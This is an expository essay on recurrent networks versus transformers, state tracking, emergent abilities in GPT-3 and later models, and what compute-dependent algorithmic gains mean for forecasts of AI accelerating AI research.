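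The trained networks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* trained networks on graphs of up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 300. Each network read a list of links and had to tell whether a path led from one node to another. If it starts at node 2 and reads the links 1→4, 2→3, 3→5 and 4→6, it only has to remember its current node, which changes from 2 to 3 and then to 5. All the networks did well at the sizes used in training, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on larger graphs. On products of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also did well, while the transformer and Mamba did much worse.

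The *Olmo Hybrid* team tested state tracking with short programs that repeatedly exchange the values of five variables. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of exchanges rose, while Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 exchanges. Without the doubled step, Gated DeltaNet scored 22 per cent, about the same as guessing among five values. In a harder version, the variables held positions in a list of bits, and after all the exchanges the network had to look up the bit at one of those positions. Only the hybrid could do this reliably, because the task requires both state tracking and recall. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length and that, under the usual conjecture, a transformer can't. A recurrent network can't either, because the list eventually becomes too long to store in its state.

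### M²RNN

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, kept the nonlinear recurrence and accepted that it must run in order. Their network has a matrix as its state:

- Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)
- Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The product of a key kₜ and a value vₜ updates a large state using few weights, as in mLSTM. The tanh and the matrix W make the update nonlinear and let the parts of the state influence one another. The forget gate fₜ depends only on the layer's input, as in Mamba.

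Mishra and colleagues trained this network to track rearrangements of three objects over 128 steps and then tested it on sequences of up to 512. It was at least 99.5 per cent accurate throughout, and so was a GRU, which has no matrix state. The ability therefore seems to come from the nonlinear recurrence. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with the doubled step. A variant that takes two such steps per token was almost perfect up to 256 steps but got worse on longer sequences.

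That failure does not necessarily contradict the *Olmo Hybrid* result, because the two tests differed. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, which may be too much for a layer that makes only one per token. *Olmo Hybrid* also trained its networks on programs that revealed some intermediate values. Tracking three objects is within TC⁰, so the *M²RNN* test shows what the networks learned, not what they could represent. The same is true of the parity test in *ParaRNN*.

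### Writing out the steps

A transformer can regain sequential steps by generating text. In the cups game, it can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the swap just made, so a fixed number of layers is enough to compute it. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model never reads its own output.

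Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. How much these steps add depends on how many there are, as Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey explains. The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | only those in TC⁰ |
| About n | all those that need a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but none that take much more than n² time |
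| Any fixed power of n | exactly those in P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the five-cup game as an example of what becomes possible with about n steps. These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out, they don't show that a model will learn to use the steps well.

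Recording every arrangement takes time and tokens. For a thousand swaps, a transformer has to write at least a thousand tokens, which with 32 layers means at least 32,000 layer computations in a row instead of 32. A recurrent network does the same work as it reads, without writing any tokens. But it has to process every text in order, even when the text doesn't require it, while a transformer takes the extra steps only when it writes them out.

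Training on written steps can still run in parallel if the steps are already in the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own steps before it can learn from them, so this part of training is sequential again.

A transformer can solve any problem in P if it writes enough intermediate steps. If generating those steps counts as part of the model's computation, the transformer loses efficiency on sequential problems but can still solve them. If it must answer immediately, it loses the ability to solve some of them, provided the conjectures hold.

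*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that sequential computation will be essential to further progress because more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation. The paper compares an easy Sudoku, in which a player can fill many squares independently, with a hard one, in which each square depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

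They call a problem serial only if the number of rounds it needs grows faster than any power of log n. This is stricter than being outside TC⁰, and under it the cups game counts as parallel. They also prove that repetition alone doesn't make a computation serial. A diffusion model, which refines a noisy answer over many rounds, stays within TC⁰ if the network inside it does, no matter how many rounds it runs. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an answer of fixed size.

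The experimental evidence comes from other groups' tests of reasoning models. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. On a set of PhD-level science questions, voting stopped improving scores while longer reasoning continued to improve them. These results fit the hypothesis, but voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, and a better method might have narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that even when a problem is serial in the worst case, most practical examples may have parallel solutions, or approximate solutions that are good enough.

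### Whether ordinary language needs these computations

In practice, transformers lose track of a changing state in much shorter sequences than the theory requires, and recurrent networks fail to copy strings that would fit in their state. But most sentences don't require a reader to follow a hundred swaps, so a model can be bad at tracking state and still predict text well.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues argue that the lost computations still matter. They treat language modelling as many separate tasks. A network that can represent more of these tasks should learn more from each token, and its average loss should fall even on text unrelated to state tracking. To test this, they trained transformers and hybrids with 60 million to a billion weights. The scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the hybrid used its training text more efficiently. They project that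 a transformer would need 1.3 times as much text as the hybrid at a billion weights and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. They present the link between what a network can compute and its loss as a hypothesis.

The full-size model's scores don't fit this explanation very well. State tracking should help most with programs, yet after the main phase of training Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6) and higher on multiple-choice science questions (67.4 against 64.0). Further training on selected data put it slightly ahead on code (32.9 against 32.1). This is only indirect evidence, because writing code isn't the same as working out what it does.

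The language models in *M²RNN* provide a better comparison, because some of the hybrids had recurrent layers that can't track state well. Mishra and colleagues trained all the models on the same 100 billion tokens. The larger models were mixtures of experts with 7 billion weights, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token. In the standard hybrids, one layer in eight used attention. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text.

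| Network | 410 million weights | 7 billion, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.32 | 14.94 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 21.89 | 13.51 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 21.59 | 13.10 |
| Hybrid with M²RNN | 21.53 | 13.00 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and one M²RNN layer | 21.39 | 13.07 |

The M²RNN hybrid beat the Gated DeltaNet hybrid by about 0.4 points at the smaller size and 0.5 at the larger, with recurrent states a third as large. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear recurrence. But the M²RNN hybrid beat the Mamba-2 hybrid by only 0.06 and 0.1 points, even though Mamba-2's updates are too simple to track state as M²RNN does. If ordinary text often required such tracking, the lead over the Mamba-2 hybrid should have been much larger.

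The size of the state mattered more. Among four nonlinear recurrent networks without attention, each with about 410 million weights, the plain one had a perplexity of 33.45. Adding only a forget gate reduced this to about 27, adding only a matrix state reduced it to about 26, and adding both reduced it to 22.97.

Developers may be able to recover the lost computations without slowing training much. Replacing a single recurrent layer in the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with M²RNN gave most of the improvement at the larger size and slowed training by no more than 6 per cent.

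## Whether larger training runs produced new abilities

OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same text, and only the largest could reliably add two-digit numbers. Larger training runs therefore produced abilities that smaller ones did not. Researchers still disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly, and about whether two different architectures have the same abilities once they reach the same loss.

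### The growth of training compute from 2017 to 2020

The big translation transformer of 2017 had a published training compute of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for that model, nearly 14,000 times as much. But the 2017 figure is based on chip time. The usual count of operations per weight gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the translation model, which makes the increase about 33,000-fold.

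| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation transformer, big | 2017 | 213 million | 7.5 billion per language | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | about 100 million | 100 billion (assumed) | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100 billion (assumed) | about 9 × 10²⁰ |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
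| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

BERT and T5 are transformers from Google. Training T5 took fewer operations than its size suggests because each token passes through only half of its weights.

GPT-3 had 820 times as many weights as the translation model and trained on 40 times as many tokens, which together account for the 33,000-fold rise. The rise can also be divided into faster chips and more chip-days. Brown and colleagues used Nvidia's V100 chips instead of the P100s of 2017. If GPT-3's training ran at a third to a half of peak speed, it took 58,000 to 87,000 chip-days, compared with 28 for the translation model.

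| Source of growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 13 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Chip-days | 2,100 to 3,100 |

Brown and colleagues state only that they used part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, so it is uncertain how many chips they used and how long the run took. For the same number of chip-days, the run would have taken two to three months with 1,000 chips, or 12 to 17 days with 5,000.

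Better utilisation contributed almost nothing to this growth, since the translation model already ran at about 42 per cent of peak throughput. Both models are transformers, so the starting figure includes the hardware gain from position-parallel training. OpenAI got most of the increase by using far more chip time, and much of the rest from Nvidia's faster chips.

### GPT-3's results at eight sizes

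Brown and colleagues trained each of the eight models on 300 billion tokens, with the same kind of network and the same objective. They tested the models mainly by few-shot prompting, a form of in-context learning in which the prompt contains solved examples followed by a new problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on addition problems and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

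| Weights | Training FLOP | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
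| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 71.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

General knowledge improved steadily, while accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero through six model sizes and then rose to 80 per cent. Part of the final jump comes from the uneven spacing of the models. The largest took 13.6 times as much compute as the next largest, while each of the other models took 1.7 to 2.9 times as much as the one below it. A model with 50 billion weights might have scored somewhere in between.

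GPT-3 evidently did not just memorise the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the answers.

The results also depended on the prompt. The model with 13 billion weights got 73.0 per cent of the two-digit sums right after a single example, but only 55.5 per cent after fifty. Another task was to recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters. The largest model did this 67 per cent of the time with a hundred examples and 8 per cent with none. Models of every size failed at other tasks, such as reliably restoring a word spelled backwards, which is harder for a network that processes tokens of several letters at once.

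### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance on a task that requires such an ability stays close to chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. By their definition, the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

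"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples of abilities that appeared in larger training runs. Three-digit arithmetic emerged at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit arithmetic emerged at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The 13-billion-weight model did better than chance on three-digit additions but still got more than nine in ten wrong. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning helped only above about 10²³ FLOP.

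One of their cases shows the risk of blaming the architecture too soon. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be the architecture or the training objective, and that a model that reads in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without such a change.

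In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Perfect answers |
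|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, while the share of perfect answers barely moves at first, then rises from 11 to 60 per cent in the last step. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his colleagues found this pattern in addition problems, where larger models got more and more of the digits right.

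Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models scoring near chance. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had reported the same for arithmetic, but it also described distinct phases of learning. The smallest models gave little probability to any sensible answer when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. Larger ones gave George Washington the highest probability for both, and only the largest got both right. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while models go from failing to distinguish two questions to answering each correctly.

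Changing the score also changes what it measures. People usually want the exact answer, because a calculator that gets four digits out of five right is useless. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance, a measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used, correlated poorly with the share of exact answers on a word-unscrambling task.

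The objection weakens the claim that new abilities are unpredictable much more than the claim that larger runs produced them. Even if accuracy per token rose smoothly, the 125-million-weight GPT-3 model could not do three-digit addition, and the 175-billion-weight model usually could.

### Thresholds in loss and sudden learning

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured scale by loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

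On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues then checked whether this threshold came from the way answers were scored. For the exam questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and still found the threshold.

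A model with only 1.5 billion weights crossed it too, after training on enough text. The ability therefore required a long training run but not a large network. None of the smaller runs, which used up to 500 billion tokens and 6 billion weights, scored clearly above chance on these four sets. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (July 2025), which studied a narrower skill, also found that abilities appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes, though the smallest model was a partial exception.

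Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined individual training runs of Pythia transformers with 14 million to 410 million weights. They used ten models of each size, which differed only in their random starting point. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero for much of training and then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model. On Schaeffer and colleagues' account, this probability should rise smoothly.

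The timing of the jump varied by chance. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it sooner on average. The jump happened as particular attention patterns formed, such as those that make up an induction head. When Baherwani and colleagues took the model saved just before the jump and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into it, the model recovered most of the improvement.

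The overall loss can still fall smoothly despite these sudden jumps if a model learns thousands of small skills at different times. The jumps also make the GPT-3 results harder to interpret, because Brown and colleagues trained one model of each size. Near a threshold, a second model with different starting weights might have done noticeably better or worse. The experiment is limited because it followed single prompts in small models.

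*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different reason for thresholds. In its retrieval task, a transformer needs a minimum number of layers for each level of difficulty, regardless of how its answers are scored. GPT-3's versions had 12 to 96 layers, so larger models could have crossed such thresholds. But adding layers to a narrow network is also possible, and takes much less compute than making the whole model larger.

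Few-shot tests can understate what small models have learned. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that further training on a task can bring out abilities in smaller models that prompting doesn't reveal. Wei and colleagues similarly note that training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion weights, but another team later got it to work with 11 billion.

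There is still no settled view. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For the transformer's history, how suddenly abilities emerge matters less than how much compute a model needs to become useful, and almost every study finds that more training brings a model closer to being useful.

### Equal loss and equal ability

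Du and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so their results don't show whether an LSTM that reached the same loss as a transformer would have the same abilities. If it would, architecture matters only through the loss a network reaches for its compute, and the compute-equivalent gain captures everything important. If not, the compute-equivalent gain leaves out some of the transformer's advantage.

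Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *LLMs on the Line*. They analysed over 6,000 saved models, including Llama transformers and recurrent Mamba models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to common-sense and exam questions. The table shows models with about 420 million weights after roughly 8 billion training tokens.

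| Training text | Network | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Changing the network moved the loss on answers by at most 0.16, while changing the training text from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised it by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba. The change of text hardly affected the loss on general text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a conclusion close to the efficiency view, that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency and should look to the data to improve task performance.

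However, training a model of this size on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute at which three-digit arithmetic emerged in GPT-3. Mamba never beat chance on the harder set of science questions, so on that test the networks can't have shared an ability that Mamba lacked. The questions are also short, so they don't test the weakness of a fixed-size state.

Networks with equal loss can differ in ability on long inputs, as Mamba's failures in the phone-number test of Jelassi and colleagues showed. The difference can also favour recurrent networks, as in tests of state tracking. Such gaps barely affect average loss because few tokens depend on the skill being tested. If 2 per cent of tokens require exact recall, and one network's loss on those tokens is 1 nat higher than another's, this adds only 0.02 nats to its average loss. A slight improvement on the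 other tokens would cancel that out.

Training methods can also change how task accuracy relates to perplexity. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually adding layers during training had this effect.

The efficiency view is therefore incomplete, but only for particular skills. A recurrent network that reached GPT-3's loss would probably have answered trivia questions about as well, because the knowledge is in the weights. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly without examples in the prompt, and examples added only seven points. The recurrent network should also have been able to do addition, since the solved examples mainly show what the task is, and a small state can record that. Looking up one exact detail in a 2,000-token prompt would have been harder. Nobody has trained a purely recurrent network on GPT-3's data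 to the same loss and compared the two models.

Reaching that loss might have been the bigger obstacle. If three-digit arithmetic emerges at the same loss in LSTMs and transformers, Ho and colleagues' sevenfold gain implies that an LSTM would have needed about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated 352-fold gain implies 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 26 times as much as GPT-3. Under either estimate, the transformer's advantage for this skill is an efficiency gain, but under the second, it determined whether anyone could afford to train a network with the skill in 2020.

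### Data, objective, money and confidence

More compute helped only with enough text to train on. The translation models of 2017 needed sentences that people had translated, while GPT-3's main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, by removing near-duplicates and keeping mostly pages that resembled good reference texts. They also added books and Wikipedia.

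Better data can also lower the threshold for an ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 was near chance but a 62-billion-weight version of PaLM was not, despite its fewer weights and less training compute. They suggest better training text and changes to the architecture as possible reasons. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion weights and less compute than GPT-3, beat it on the MMLU exam because of more training tokens and better filtering. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that success at arithmetic is closely correlated with how often the numbers appear in the training text.

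Predicting the next token requires no labels or translations, so almost any writing can serve as training data. Recurrent language models used the same objective, and Brown and colleagues credit pre-trained recurrent networks as predecessors of their method. The idea of learning general abilities from raw text therefore predates the transformer, which made it more effective for each unit of compute.

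Someone also had to decide that a training run thousands of times larger was worth the cost. Critics at the time argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. They pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, where doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0 to 76.2 per cent without examples in the prompt, and to 86.4 per cent with them.

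OpenAI had reason to expect such gains. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had measured how loss falls with compute and predicted that a giant language model would keep improving. Their scaling laws guided the choice of model size and data. When Brown and colleagues increased compute by two more orders of magnitude, the loss stayed close to the prediction.

Scaling laws for loss gave developers reason to believe that a larger run would be worthwhile, but no way to predict which abilities would appear. Hestness and colleagues had found similarly regular curves for recurrent language models in 2017, so developers didn't strictly need the transformer to be confident in scaling up. But a developer comparing the curves for the two architectures in 2020 would have expected more from a transformer for the same money.

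## What the classification means for forecasts of AI improving AI

Forecasters disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could bring very fast progress without more chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. Their main evidence is how quickly algorithms improved in the past, and the transformer may account for most of that improvement. If the transformer cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, similar discoveries would help at any scale, including on the chips developers already have. If its gain grew with compute, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running an old idea on more chips.

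Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Claude led about 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by Claude models reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The evaluation group METR then spent 11 weeks examining whether this was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Its researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but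 this doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When progress feeds on itself

Forecasting models usually describe the feedback with one number, r, the returns to software research. If software efficiency S grows as Eʳ, where E is the total research effort so far, each doubling of E multiplies S by 2ʳ. Doubling S halves the compute needed for a given result.

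Once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also speeds up research, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. If the rate of research is proportional to the software level S, the time to double cumulative research E is proportional to E/S, or E¹⁻ʳ. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before if r = 2, so progress explodes, but 1.4 times as long if r = 0.5, so progress slows down.

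Epoch AI's article on software progress notes that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that software efficiency triples each year, but the article estimates that it grows about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Since r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, replacing threefold with tenfold would roughly double those estimates.

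But these estimates assume that research produced all of the gain. If half of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger training runs, r should be halved, which would cancel the increase. The author concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though he still put the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15 per cent.

### How much past progress needed more chips

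Gundlach and colleagues quantify Byrnes's point that growth in compute can be mistaken for new ideas. They consider mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows each year. Compared with LSTMs, these models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement over that baseline is zero. Someone who expected the 63 per cent gains to continue with a fixed stock of chips would be counting on progress that requires new discoveries.

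Forethought, a research group, estimated in a 2026 analysis that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

Those figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which extended its results to 2025, as MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains. The current version stops at 2023 and gives a total of 3,360. The revision doesn't undermine Forethought's main point. With the current exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM still grows about 40-fold as its training compute rises from 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think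 algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from Moore's law.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this dependence to an extreme in a simple model. Better algorithms raise an AI system's capability in proportion to their quality, A, as long as A is below the training compute, T. If T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become.

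Researchers have made substantial progress at fixed compute. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from better data and better model designs multiply, they come to 44-fold in six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a doubling about every 13 months, not counting the switch from LSTMs. Most of that gain came from data, so a forecast based only on architectures would miss most of what researchers can do with the chips they have.

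But some improvements in data are less useful for a feedback loop. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but it doesn't by itself improve the best models. Better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might improve them, and Epoch AI's author thinks an explosion could conceivably come from those tasks alone.

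### Why a growing gain can count for or against an explosion

Forethought contrasts two accounts of how researchers find efficiency improvements. In one, they draw on a single pool of improvements, each of which reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. In the other, larger training runs give them new pools of improvements that were worth little at smaller scales. If the second is right, past progress depended on growing compute, and progress on a fixed stock of chips should be slower than the historical rate suggests.

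But the same picture also makes the past a poorer guide, because the pool of algorithms that opens at the next scale could be much richer than the earlier ones. Forethought suggests that if developers first scaled up from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP, an explosion at that point might draw on many algorithms that are useless today. It supports this by noting that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can.

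Measurements support the argument for slower progress, while the argument for richer pools rests mostly on analogy. The richer-pools argument also concerns an explosion that follows a huge increase in compute, so it gives little reason to expect one on today's chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a more relevant reason for doubt. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because their runs kept getting larger. An AI system with fixed compute would have more reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as some university laboratories do now.

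### The cost of discovering the transformer

A method that helps most in large training runs may still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025) estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the training runs in "Attention Is All You Need" took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed could perform that much computation in about 28 hours. One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest according to Forethought, uses 2.5 million times as much compute.

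Vaswani and colleagues' model beat the best translation systems immediately, so they could see its advantage without a larger run. Barnett's figure leaves out failed experiments and the earlier research on attention, so the discovery took more resources than the figure counts. It also leaves out the later work that showed how well transformers scale.

Josephson (2025), in the Epoch AI guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, was more pessimistic about research with limited compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which he co-wrote, measured a combined gain of 3.5 from three improvements that work at any scale, using a model with 165 million weights. Josephson put the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 in large runs and attributed perhaps 99 per cent of all past gains to methods that depend on compute. He argued that such methods need a lot of compute to develop and test, which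 would make a software intelligence explosion harder.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a copy of the essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that this confuses the scale at which an advance yields its gains with the scale needed to discover it. The three largest advances in the essay are the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, Shazeer's 2019 method of sharing keys and values among attention heads. Researchers found all three with about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. The commenter argued that what matters is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict which methods will work in large runs.

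The objection is strongest for multi-query attention, Josephson's main example of a benefit that doesn't show up in small models. Shazeer designed multi-query attention to speed up generation, and it made generation about 12 times as fast even in the small model he tested. Josephson's team measured its effect on training loss instead.

Later discoveries used more compute. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took negligible compute to discover, mostly because they computed the same result more efficiently. For the rest, the compute used for each paper grew about 2.5-fold a year. DeepSeek's more compact form of attention took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP to develop, nearly 4,000 times as much as the transformer. Researchers might have managed with less compute than they used.

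### Improvements that small tests would miss

The transformer was easy to notice because it already did better than existing methods in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other methods might do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones, so limits on compute could stop researchers from discovering them as well as from using them.

Suppose a new method needs three times as much compute as the old one to match a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Suppose also that its performance relative to the old method improves about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its own compute, as the transformer's did relative to the LSTM.

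| Compute used by the new method | Compared with the old method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | needs 7.3 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | needs 3 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | needs 1.2 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | saves a factor of 2 |
| 10²⁶ | saves a factor of about 400 |

A researcher who tested the method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would discard it, but one who compared the first three rows would see the disadvantage shrink and have a reason to continue. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper slope this way, but the wide range around their total shows that small runs are better for detecting that a gain grows than for predicting how large it will become.

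ParaLSTM may be a real example. It trailed the transformer at the smallest size tested and led at the largest, though poor tuning of the larger transformers might explain the reversal. The opposite also happens. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Careful extrapolation can reduce both kinds of error. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could run many such comparisons, but each would use chips that could otherwise train models or run more AI researchers. One commenter guessed that cutting compute to a fifth would slow human researchers' progress by a factor of 2 and a fully automated laboratory's by a factor of 3.5.

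A leading company's stock of chips can be fixed without being small. Josephson acknowledges that the "small" experiments at such companies use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising methods. His argument therefore applies more strongly to researchers with few chips than to an automated laboratory that keeps a leading company's existing chips.

### Caps on training runs

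Forethought discusses a proposal to slow AI development by capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute. The proposal would also ban algorithmic research, because it assumes that the compute needed for any given ability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a run that used 243 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the multiple would be only about 25. Forethought therefore thinks a cap would work better than its supporters assumed, with less need to ban research.

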